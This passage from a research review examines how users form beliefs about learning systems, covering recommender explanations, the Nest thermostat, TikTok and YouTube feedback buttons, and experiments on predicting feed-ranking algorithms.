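It is less clear whether understanding led to better control. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and final soundness scores did not predict satisfaction either. Kulesza and colleagues instead point to how much each person's score changed. People whose scores rose most were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, though the change in score explained only 7% of the variation in answers. They also spent less time adjusting it. The link between improvement and satisfaction with the playlists just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053),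 so the paper's claim that these participants were "significantly more likely" to get AuPair working to their satisfaction is slightly overstated.

The direction of cause is also unclear. In the taught group, people whose scores improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), while in the untaught group the two were unrelated (0.01). The researchers take this as evidence that better understanding led to more effective adjusting, because if adjusting taught people how AuPair worked, it should have taught the untaught group too. But with about 30 people in each group, two correlations would differ by this much by chance about 13% of the time. Adjusting may also teach people, but only those who already know enough to interpret the results.

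### What an explanation has to cover

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) compared explanations that differed in soundness, or how true they are of the system, and completeness, or how much of the system they cover. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and read paper sheets that explained the choices. The recommender picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, and picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees that tested features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound sheets showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound gave a single feature as the reason. The most complete sheets included a diagram of the whole process.

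Participants whose sheets were both sound and complete got three of the four highest scores for understanding. Those with sound but incomplete sheets got some of the lowest scores, perhaps because they spent so long trying to understand the trees. More people understood how the recommender chose artists when the sheets were more complete, but fewer did when the sheets were more sound. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, although people given the oversimplified sheets trusted them least.

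These results are tentative because each version had only four or five participants, in a single session. However, every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used. Office workers had likewise forgotten the sensors named on their screens, so supplying correct information does not guarantee that people will use it.

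### One-off changes that became habits

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a weekly schedule from the changes people made to the temperature, took about a week to produce a first version, and kept revising it. A separate feature saved energy when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households with a Nest, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households, and many of these men worked in software. The manufacturer had not published its algorithm, so Yang and Newman had no full account of the update rule to score participants' beliefs against.

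Many participants had expected the Nest to work out what they normally wanted. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked hot weather, and the Nest treated this as a lasting preference. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he complained. In another household, the Nest did the opposite and kept changing the temperature back, and the owner called it "arrogant".

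Several people concluded that the Nest merely memorised their adjustments. This was roughly right, since it built its schedule only from changes to the controls and could not detect the reasons for them. The inference was also useful to one man, who had played with the dial constantly in his first week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and from then on made no more than three changes a day.

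Participants were much less sure how quickly the Nest learned and whether it had stopped. One wondered if changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and how long it would need to pick up a new pattern. Another could not tell whether it had finished learning. The man who had limited his changes later deleted some temporary settings from the schedule, and the Nest then stopped updating the schedule. He never found out why, and thought it was probably his own fault.

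These households wanted the thermostat to ignore one-off changes but adapt quickly to new routines, and a single learning rate can't do both well. Suppose a thermostat moves its evening setting part of the way towards whatever temperature the user last chose, and the setting is 74°F when a guest asks for 68°F. With a learning rate of 0.5, that one change lowers the next evening's setting by three degrees. With a rate of 0.1, it lowers it by only 0.6 degrees, which the household would hardly notice. But if the household then wants 68°F every evening and keeps choosing it, the setting gets within a degree after three evenings at the higher rate and 18 at the lower one. The Nest's actual rule may have been quite different, but any thermostat that learns only from the dial has this problem, because the first evening of a new routine looks the same as a one-off.

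Newer systems can have the same problem. *AdaHome* (2026) reports simulated tests of home assistants built on language models. One of them stored people's preferences and added them to the model's context when needed. It followed stable preferences 52.5% of the time, but after a temporary change it went back to the old preference in only 10% of cases.

### Recent long-term studies

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few newer studies to compare users' beliefs with a known algorithm, and it also involves heating. The researchers fitted smart radiator valves in ten homes in early 2023. An application called Squid controlled the valves and learned how warm people wanted the room to be at different electricity prices. Whenever someone changed the temperature by hand, Squid added the current price and the new temperature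 to its data and adjusted a straight line relating the two. The 18 users had half an hour of training and could look at charts of what Squid had learned, which was much more help than Nest owners had.

After about three weeks, most users could describe what Squid took into account and what it would do when the energy price rose. McAreavey and colleagues found no particular evidence that users understood how it updated itself. One user was unsure whether a correction applied only to the current part of the week or to every part. Two others were puzzled that Squid displayed a preferred temperature for when energy was free, because energy had never been free and they had never chosen that temperature.

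The explanation is in Squid's code, which started with the assumption that people would want 22°C if energy were free, and 0.245 degrees less for each extra penny per unit. At the average price of 12.5p, this gives 22 − 0.245 × 12.5, or about 18.9°C. One of the puzzled users said she always picked 19°C. At an average price, her choice would have matched the starting assumption almost exactly and left the 22°C nearly unchanged. She couldn't have discovered this by using the radiator, because the 22°C came from the developers.

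An earlier heating system called SmartThermo used the same method but gave users less information. According to McAreavey and colleagues, most of its users understood it fairly well, but three of the 20 had never thought about what it was learning, and several thought it learned temperatures by time of day, regardless of price. If prices follow a similar pattern every day, users would expect much the same temperatures whether they thought the system learned by time or by price, so ordinary use would give them little reason to switch from one theory to the other.

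Other recent studies followed people for longer but measured different things. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked perceptions of a chatbot over four weeks, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) related people's motives for using AI to problems a year later. The closest to the present question is *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third kept nothing from one day to the next. People's ratings of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A chatbot can therefore seem to improve while staying the same. But these ratings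 don't show that anyone thought it was learning, and people may just have got better at using it.

### Why weeks of use taught so little

People mostly learn from ordinary use whether they like the result. A worker who sees a green screen and finds the manager busy learns that the estimate was wrong, but not which sensor caused the error. AuPair's users heard the next song but got no explanation for the choice. The Nest was more informative in one respect, because it displayed the schedule it had learned, which helped people see that the thermostat was copying their adjustments.

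Testing a system properly also takes effort that few people want to put into a thermostat. It could mean living in an uncomfortable house for several evenings while changing nothing else. Yang and Newman found that people seldom wanted to understand the Nest unless something had gone wrong, and then they often looked for a workaround. One man's house got hot while he was working at home because the Nest had switched to its energy-saving setting. He turned off the motion feature, but still walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. Because he did both, he couldn't tell whether the walks made any difference.

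Use can teach people more in other circumstances. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in which repeated use of gesture-recognition software taught people the most important points about how it worked. Users of such software typically provide the training examples themselves and can test the result immediately. Similarly, people who teach robots can correct their teaching when they see what the robot does.

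People stopped paying attention to the Nest because it worked well enough. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) went back to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many participants could not remember when they had last checked the schedule or the record of energy use. One had not looked for about a year but had faith in the device, partly because "it's fancy and it lights up".

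When the researchers asked people to look at these records, four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. One man's air conditioning had been keeping his empty house at 80°F at weekends, although on other days he let it reach 85°F while he was out. A woman believed that the Nest sensed when the family was home and knew what temperatures they liked, but one of the couple's two Nests had no schedule, even though its learning feature was on. Until the interviews, these households had thought everything was working as expected.

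## Which actions a feed learns from: beliefs about TikTok and YouTube

The Nest built its schedule from a single control, the dial, but a video feed can learn from many of its users' actions, including some they don't think of as instructions. TikTok's main screen, the For You page, plays an endless series of videos that an algorithm picks, and the viewer swipes to move on. Likes, follows, shares and the number of seconds a video plays can all affect what comes next. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's advice on shaping the page, which is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

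Users have firm views about which of their actions affect their feed, and researchers have tested several of these views using automated accounts and real viewing histories. Some correct beliefs come from sources other than using the app, since TikTok has said publicly that it considers whether people watch a video to the end.

### Hashtags, searches and friends

In *Trick and Please*, Klug, Qin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 TikTok users about what makes the algorithm promote a video, then tested their assumptions about hashtags, posting time and engagement on a large collection of videos. According to a summary in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), users were wrong to assume that very popular hashtags such as #foryou make a video more likely to be recommended. Videos with a lot of engagement were more likely to be recommended, as users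 had assumed. That belief is at least partly right, but a video also collects likes because TikTok has already shown it to many people. The effect of posting time is just as hard to judge from such data, since a video posted in the evening may do well because more people are awake.

Those beliefs are mostly of use to people who post videos. For viewers, the closest study is by Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, who interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23. All of them had tried to get rid of some kind of video, such as stand-up comedy, weight loss or weddings. They had several theories about why they were getting it:

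- A single search can fill the feed for weeks. One man's friend had borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos tagged #antibiotics had appeared ever since. None of the audits below isolates the effect of one search, so this remains untested.
- A video left looping by accident counts as interest. This is probably right. Vombatkere and colleagues describe a Wall Street Journal investigation with over 100 automated accounts, which found that watch time alone had a strong effect.
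- Friends' viewing spills over into one's own feed. This is also untested, and the participants' evidence for it was weak. One of them began to get car videos after visiting her partner's page to look at his cars, but the visit itself could have been the cause.
- The feed pushes whatever is popular. This is partly right. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, analysed viewing histories that 100 TikTok users had donated, and found that the videos people were shown had fewer and fewer likes as the months went by. Popularity seems to matter less once the system has more to go on.

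To remove the videos, nine of the 14 scrolled past them as fast as they could. Only two used the "Not interested" button. Two others set up keyword filters, and one of them blocked "marriage", "bride", "bridesmaids" and several similar words. The filter removed videos with those words, but wedding videos without them kept appearing.

Vera and Ghosh call this apparent failure to respond "algorithmic persistence". They had no record of what the feeds showed, and they recruited people who had a complaint. Anyone who had pressed a button once and stopped seeing wedding content would have had little reason to volunteer.

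### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested both of these tactics in a May 2026 audit. They used automated accounts on the mobile app and covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, they ran the same experiment five times, in three phases of 200 videos.

1. A new account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, playing those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.
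2. The researchers copied that account's For You history to four new accounts. Two of them skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching videos on the topic.

The copying, which the researchers call cloning, makes the comparison fair. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about the first account's viewing, altered it and resent it for the new accounts, so that TikTok treated them as having watched the same videos. As a check, they made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. TikTok offered all four clones about as much cooking as the original, and far more than it offered three blank accounts.

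The feeds adapted quickly. In the cooking run that the paper reports, 89 of the 200 videos had been about cooking by the end of the first phase, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The counts were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness. A language model sorted the videos by topic, and in a test it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true cooking count was probably higher.

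In a preliminary test, skipping cooking videos and pressing "Not interested" both reduced how many appeared in the feed. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, compared with 16% for accounts that skipped them (a fall of almost half) and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested" (a fall of 84%). The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

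Results varied more in the full experiment. In this table, "came back" means that an account that resumed watching the topic got significantly more of it than its twin, which kept signalling disinterest.

| Topic | Runs where "Not interested" beat skipping | Runs where the topic came back after skipping | Runs where it came back after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
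| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The nine people who scrolled away quickly were right that this sends a signal, but most of them didn't use a button that usually works better. This is partly understandable, because TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Both participants who used it had trouble finding it at first.

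Two details of the design affect how far these results apply to ordinary viewers. The accounts that skipped videos skipped every one, so they gave TikTok no sign that they disliked cooking more than other topics. A person who skips cooking but lingers over football gives a clearer signal and might get a bigger effect. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched the video, so the button worked even though watching a video normally counts in its favour.

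The last two columns of the table need some care too. The topic came back only after accounts had started watching every such video they were offered, which is what ought to happen in a feed that follows its user's interests. Accounts that had pressed "Not interested" were also offered fewer videos on the topic, so they had fewer chances to show renewed interest. With only 200 videos per account, the strict test will have missed some real increases. If one account saw 10 videos on the topic and its twin saw 22, the difference would not have been significant.

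### Likes and the videos that follow

Many TikTok users believe that when they like a video, the next few will be more like it. Masood and colleagues tested this belief on the donated histories. To measure how different any two videos were, they used an AI model that processes video and sound to turn each video into a list of 100 numbers. On this scale, two video-game clips were 28 apart, while a game clip and a concert were about 58 apart.

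The belief that a like reshapes the feed at once is wrong, or at least any such effect is too small to show. If it were right, the videos after a like would be closer to the liked video than those before it, but they were slightly further away. The next 10 videos were on average 4.6 further from the liked video than the previous 10, and a much smaller gap remained across 100 videos either side. Shares gave the same result.

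Likes may still have an effect. People tend to like a video in the middle of a run of similar ones, and such runs eventually end, so the next videos would probably have been less similar anyway. The histories can't show what TikTok would have played if the person hadn't liked the video.

Experiments suggest that likes do count over a longer period. Vombatkere and colleagues report that Boeker and Urman (2022), using automated accounts, found that following a creator influenced the feed most and liking second most. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learned by trial and error which interactions, such as likes, would push a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic. They demonstrated it in eight experiments.

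Vombatkere and colleagues found the same order of importance in real people's histories, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, while those with the least personalised feeds had liked 3%. The two groups skipped similar shares of videos within a second, at 11% and 9%. However, the method counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one that the user had recently liked, so people who like a lot of videos would score higher even if TikTok ignored likes completely.

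### YouTube's four controls

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, with 22,722 volunteers. Each had installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history", depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. In a control group, it sent nothing. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the method, 6,147 people rejected at least one video, averaging about five each.

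The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. If the two were too similar, they counted the recommendation as bad. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a summary for the public, gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented, compared with the control group:

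- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- "Remove from watch history": 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 users of the extension about their past attempts to control YouTube. *'Nothing changed'* reports that, of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that nothing had changed, 27.6% felt that something had, and 23.0% gave a mixed answer. The respondents had volunteered for a project about unwanted videos, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

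All four controls had some effect in Mozilla's experiment, which contradicts the statement in Mozilla's public summary that people who feel the controls do nothing are right. That belief is close to the truth for "Not interested" and "Dislike", but wrong for "Don't recommend channel". *Meager and inadequate* reports that this button cut recommendations from the rejected channel from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. Some survey respondents had described its effect quite precisely, saying that it mostly got rid of the channel but that similar videos from other channels took its place.

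YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. On this view, the button has not failed if a user is then shown another horror compilation from a different channel. Mozilla had already accepted that one press need not suppress a whole topic, but argued that people have no other tools for doing so. YouTube has a fair objection to calling the buttons broken, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group. It also confirms that the buttons do less than many people expect.

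### Why a second test of YouTube found the opposite

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ranked the buttons very differently. In August 2022, their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeated a single action to remove the topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

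Repetition is probably the main reason for the gap between 11% and 88%. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Liu and colleagues had their accounts press the button on the first homepage video about the topic, reload the page and repeat. If each press removed 11% of what was left, 18 presses would remove 88%, since 0.89 to the power of 18 is about 0.12. YouTube's actual rule is unknown and may be nothing like this, but the calculation shows that a button with a small effect per press can have a large effect when pressed repeatedly.

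Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers may have kept watching videos similar to those they rejected, and could still use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the control group pressed those buttons, the difference between the groups would shrink. Mozilla's figures may therefore be somewhat too low, although they come from real people with ordinary habits rather than from automated accounts.

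In the same paper's survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used it to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5 and thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better. Mozilla's experiment supports that ranking, but the test with automated accounts contradicts it. The users seem partly right, because blocking the channel does more for someone who presses a button a few times, while "Not interested" does more for someone determined to clear a topic from the homepage. Both tests date from 2022, and YouTube may have changed the buttons since.

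### How a working button can seem to do nothing

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people give feedback to feeds, found that participants used "Not interested" more than any other explicit signal. Some complained that platforms did not respond to it effectively or immediately. People could get that impression for several reasons even if the button has a real effect.

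The effect may be too small to see. Suppose that 30% of a feed is about cooking and the button removes 11% of that, which leaves 26.7%. On average, a batch of 20 videos would then include a little over 5 cooking videos instead of 6. Nearly half of the people who pressed the button would see at least as many cooking videos in the next 20 as in the last 20. By the formula used earlier for a fall from 30% to 15%, detecting the change reliably would take about 2,900 videos before the press and 2,900 after it. Masood and colleagues' participants saw about 332 videos a day, so they would need more than two weeks to see that many.

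Unwanted videos may also be rare to begin with. Mozilla estimated that only about 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group were too similar to a rejected video. Preventing 11% of those would lower the share to roughly 2.0%. People never see the videos that the button blocked, so they remember only the unwanted ones that got through.

In Liu and colleagues' test, no action significantly reduced recommendations of a topic in the sidebar beside a playing video. Mozilla also found a weaker effect there, and suggested that YouTube bases those recommendations more on the current video. A viewer who mostly picks the next video from the sidebar could therefore clear a topic from the homepage and hardly notice the change.

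Finally, an effect may not last. Among Mozilla's respondents with mixed experiences, 23.7% said that their recommendations improved at first but the unwanted videos gradually returned. "The algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long," one wrote. This is probably wrong as a general account of YouTube, because the controls in Mozilla's experiment were about as effective after more than four weeks as in the first week. The TikTok audit suggests another explanation, that people start watching the topic again. A few respondents suspected this and blamed themselves for clicking on a clickbait video.

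Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake and believe that a useless button works. Masood and colleagues found that about four of a person's five most-watched topics were different the next day. So someone who presses the button to see less of one of today's main topics will often see less of it tomorrow anyway, and may credit the button, much as people did with the sham sliders described earlier.

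Many people rarely or never give negative feedback, so they have little evidence of how a feed responds to it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, and found that only about 29% of users had given negative feedback on at least one video during a period when the average user watched more than 7,000 videos.

People can judge an effect quite well when it is large and the topic is easy to recognise. One of Mozilla's respondents kept rejecting videos about music theory and estimated that they had gone from filling half of the home page to about a sixth.

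## Predicting 25 feed-ranking algorithms

Some of Mozilla's respondents could describe quite precisely what "Don't recommend channel" did, probably because its rule is easy to think of. Other rules are much harder to guess, including some that are very simple to compute. Popowski and colleagues tested which kinds of rule people can work out from a feed. They had 1,250 Americans study political posts ranked by one of 25 undisclosed algorithms, then predict which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. They preregistered their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data.

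None of the 25 algorithms learned from the participants or changed during the experiment. The results therefore show how well people infer a fixed rule from examples, which is only part of what the user of a learning system has to do.

### Three criteria for a predictable algorithm

To predict what a system will do, a person has to notice what it responds to, combine this into a coherent idea, and apply the idea to a new case. Popowski and colleagues propose one criterion for each of these steps:

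- **Available:** the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes meets this criterion, because every post displays its likes. Ranking by commas as a share of all punctuation fails it, because hardly anyone would think of looking at commas.
- **Compact:** the concept forms one idea. Writing quality is a single idea to most people. But one algorithm ranked posts by writing quality or by its opposite, depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes. Both ingredients are familiar, but no familiar idea combines them.
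- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. An algorithm that ranked posts by how caring they were failed here, because the model that scored them was not accurate enough on political posts.

They claim that people will accurately predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets all three criteria. Whether it does depends partly on who is making the prediction. For example, an image classifier that separates crows from ravens uses a concept available to few people other than birdwatchers.

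### What the participants saw

The posts came from the home feeds of many Twitter users. Each participant saw a feed with six posts from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking, followed by a banner saying that people would be unlikely to see the posts below it in a normal feed, and then six posts from the bottom eighth. Participants had to study the feed for at least a minute and could add more posts as often as they liked. They then answered ten practice questions, with feedback after each, and 30 test questions without feedback. Everyone was paid $5, plus ten cents for each correct test answer above 15, the average score from guessing.

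This is much more help than a feed normally gives its users. Participants knew that an algorithm had ranked the posts, whereas most of the Facebook users interviewed in 2015 did not know this about their own feeds. Participants also saw the posts the algorithm would have hidden, and the practice questions let them discard wrong ideas. The questions were fairly easy because each one compared a post from the top eighth with one from the bottom eighth. Neighbouring posts in a real feed usually have much closer scores.

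### Which algorithms people could predict

Participants averaged 85% correct on the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% on the 20 that failed at least one. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest average for an algorithm that met all the criteria was 79.6%, and the highest for one that did not was 61.6%. The table gives some examples.

| What the algorithm ranked by | How it computed this | Criterion failed | Average accuracy |
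|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Simple count | None | Highest of the 25 |
| Severe toxicity | Neural network used in real content moderation | None | About 80% or more |
| Writing quality | Ratings by GPT-4o, a large language model | None | About 80% or more |
| Likes, with some posts' positions swapped at random | Simple count plus noise | Aligned | Just over 60% |
| How much a post mentions time | Ratings by GPT-4o | Available | Just over 60% |
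| First-person pronouns, such as "I" | Simple count | Available | 60% or less |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | Simple count | Available | 60% or less |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Short formula | Compact | 60% or less |

The other two algorithms that met all the criteria ranked posts by how recent they were and by how factual they sounded.

### Computational and cognitive complexity

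These results show that computational complexity, or how much work a machine does to produce an output, is different from cognitive complexity, or how hard it is for a person to grasp the pattern in the outputs. People easily confuse the two. A language model needs a lot of computation to rate a post's writing, but "well-written posts come first" is easy to understand. Participants rarely noticed when the feed was counting commas, even though that takes almost no calculation.

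An earlier set of experiments kept a model's behaviour constant and changed only how people saw it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to guess what price a model would predict for New York apartments. Some saw a formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and some saw one with eight. Others saw only how many features the model used, not the formula. All versions gave the same rounded predictions on the apartments used for the main comparison.

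People guessed the model's predictions best when they could see the two-feature formula, less well when they saw no formula, and worst when they could see the eight-feature formula. An accurate description can therefore make a system harder to predict if it contains more than people can work with. This fits the criterion of compactness, though reading a formula differs from inferring a rule from examples.

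Being able to predict a system's output is different from being able to tell when it is wrong, and seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it gave a lot of weight to bathrooms and did not account for how few bedrooms went with them. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when participants saw a note about the unusual layout, so the formula had probably distracted people from the layout.

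### What participants thought the algorithms were doing

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants to describe the algorithm they had seen, and scored each description from 0 for no match with the real rule to 3 for a complete match. People whose descriptions matched completely got 97.5% of their predictions right, and those with a strong match got 90%. People who worked out the rule could therefore usually apply it, but only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a strong or complete match, and 125 of those were studying one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. The researchers report that this was 61% of the people in those five groups, although 125 would be half of them if each group had the average 50 members.

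People who did not find the rule mostly guessed features that the posts displayed. Among participants whose algorithm did not use likes, replies, retweets or views, 44% thought that it did. Other common mistakes were thinking that it used the time of posting (19%) or the post's political leaning (17%). About half of all participants named a single feature.

More than 50 people said they had added features after getting a practice question wrong. Someone who started with "newest first" might end up with "newest first, and also replies, retweets and likes". These people rarely said how the features combined. A theory like this is hard to disprove and of little use for prediction, because at least one of the features will usually match the ranking. Feed users with several loosely connected theories may have a similar problem.

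About 8% of the whole sample, roughly 100 people, got at least 80% of the test questions right even though their description of the rule matched the real one weakly or not at all. Luck can't explain this, since someone guessing would get 24 or more of 30 questions right only about once in 1,400 attempts. They did well mainly because different rules often give the same ranking. In the questions about likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views gave exactly the same answers. Ranking by low toxicity agreed with ranking by writing quality 85% of the time. One woman put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm she was predicting used likes, retweets and views.

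### Whether "if and only if" holds

Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because a person who thinks of the right concept, holds it as one idea and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The theory is informative only if someone can judge whether the criteria are met before seeing how well people predict.

In this experiment, the researchers themselves judged whether each algorithm passed or failed each criterion, and gave their reasons in an appendix. Some of the reasons are easy to accept, such as that likes are visible and that people don't look for commas. Others are debatable. The researchers counted "achievement" as available because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing successes, but a reader of political posts might not think of it. They also counted Reddit's original formula, upvotes minus downvotes, as compact, while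 acknowledging that no clear line separates a compact combination from one that is too complicated.

Popowski and colleagues suggest independent measures. They would measure availability by asking users to list rules that a feed might follow, alignment by comparing an algorithm's ratings with each user's own, and compactness by the length of the shortest description of the algorithm's intended behaviour. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* provides older evidence that such a measure of compactness can work. Feldman taught people to recognise invented species of amoeba that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. The 41 types of species differed in the length of the shortest logical rule that defined them. If a species includes amoebas with large dark nuclei and amoebas with large light ones, the shortest rule is one term, "large".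 If it includes large dark ones and small light ones, the shortest rule has four terms.

Longer rules were harder to learn. Rule length and whether the smaller group was the one labelled as the species together explained about half of the variation in performance. Rule length supports at least one of Popowski and colleagues' judgements. The algorithm that reversed its preference for good writing according to a post's likes has roughly the same form as "large and dark, or small and light", so its rule is about four times as long as one based on writing quality alone. But Feldman could count terms because the experiment fixed the features in advance. In a real feed, a rule's length depends on which concepts a person treats as single terms, and this varies between people.

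The researchers had already tested 12 algorithms in an earlier version of the experiment, including all five that met the criteria in the new one, so they knew that people predicted these five well on the whole. The 16 algorithms they added all failed at least one criterion, and participants predicted all of them poorly. The new experiment is therefore a better test of whether an algorithm must meet the criteria to be predicted well than of whether meeting them is enough. The separation between the groups is still impressive. If the classification were unrelated to accuracy, the chance that the five algorithms that met the criteria would also be the five best predicted would be 1 in 53,130.

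One algorithm from the earlier version, which ranked posts by likes divided by views, contradicted the theory. The researchers had classified it as not compact, but people predicted it significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many participants had used other rules that happened to agree with it. When a follow-up experiment used posts for which those rules no longer agreed with the algorithm, accuracy fell. The researchers left this algorithm out of the new study, partly because of its correlation with other rules and partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case.

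This explanation is convincing, but it means that predictability depends on the posts as well as the algorithm. In real feeds, likes, replies and views are often correlated, since popular posts tend to have many of all three. People can therefore predict an algorithm that fails a criterion when a simpler rule happens to give the same results, so it is too strong to say that they can predict an algorithm "only if" it meets the criteria. The "only if" claim holds up much better for structural accuracy, since only eight of the roughly 1,000 people who studied an algorithm that failed a criterion described it well.

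Participants did somewhat better than chance on the noisy algorithms, which ranked posts by likes and then swapped some of them at random. Such noise limits how accurate anyone can be. If it reversed three answers in ten, even a person who knew the rule would average only 70%. It can also make people give up a correct idea. One participant thought that the feed ranked news above opinion, which was nearly right, but dropped this theory after it gave wrong answers to some practice questions, and ended up with none.

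### Extrapolating to a feed that learns from viewing time

The experiment did not include personalised feeds, so what follows extrapolates from the theory to a feed that learns from how long its user watches each video.

Such a feed would probably do badly on availability. Popowski and colleagues give viewing time as an example of a hidden feature, and their participants strongly favoured features they could see. Users would probably overestimate how much likes matter and underestimate viewing time, which Kaplan and colleagues note strongly affects TikTok's feed. Publicity could change this, because people who have read that a feed measures viewing time don't have to think of it themselves.

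The rule "more of whatever I watch longest" is compact enough, but it no longer is once the ranking also depends on follows, likes, how new a video is and what similar users watched. Popowski and colleagues expect most real feeds to fail this compactness criterion.

Alignment could fail even if users knew that only viewing time counted. Suppose someone watches 20 seconds of a one-minute video and all of a ten-second one. The longer video ranks higher if the feed counts seconds, but the shorter one ranks higher if it counts the share watched. Users are also likely to take viewing time as a sign of enjoyment, but people stay on posts for other reasons. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed treats outrage as interest. A user who expects a feed to show what they like would mispredict such a feed, most often with posts that make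 them angry.

Learning adds a difficulty that the three criteria do not cover. The rule and the two posts determine the answer when the ranking is fixed, but when the feed learns, the answer also depends on what the user has watched. Suppose a feed scores cooking at 0.60 and football at 0.50, and moves a topic's score a tenth of the way towards zero each time the user skips a video about it. Cooking comes first, but after three skipped cooking videos its score is about 0.44 and football comes first. The rule hasn't changed, but a user who had concluded that "this feed prefers cooking" would now be wrong. To keep up, they would have to remember their own behaviour in some detail, which people who watch hundreds of videos a day can't do. Exploration would make prediction harder still, since to the user it looks much like the random swaps in the noisy algorithms.

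On this reasoning, people should be good at predicting large changes in a familiar topic, such as whether watching guitar videos tonight will bring more of them tomorrow. They should be close to chance at predicting which of two similar videos will come next, and poor at estimating how many skips it takes to get rid of a topic. Researchers could test this by repeating the paired questions with a feed that updates from viewing time, and giving half the participants a record of how long they watched each video. If the record greatly improved their predictions, the main obstacle would be remembering their viewing times. If it made little difference, they probably misunderstood how the feed uses those times.

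## Teaching a simulated dog with reward and punishment

People who train a learner with rewards and punishments give every signal on purpose, so unlike people who want fewer cooking videos in their feed, they don't have to guess which of their actions will count. But they still have to guess what a reward will lead the learner to do. In experiments with simulated dogs, people judged the learner's progress fairly well but misjudged how a standard reinforcement learner would use their feedback. Such a learner uses trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time.

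### Two ways to learn from praise

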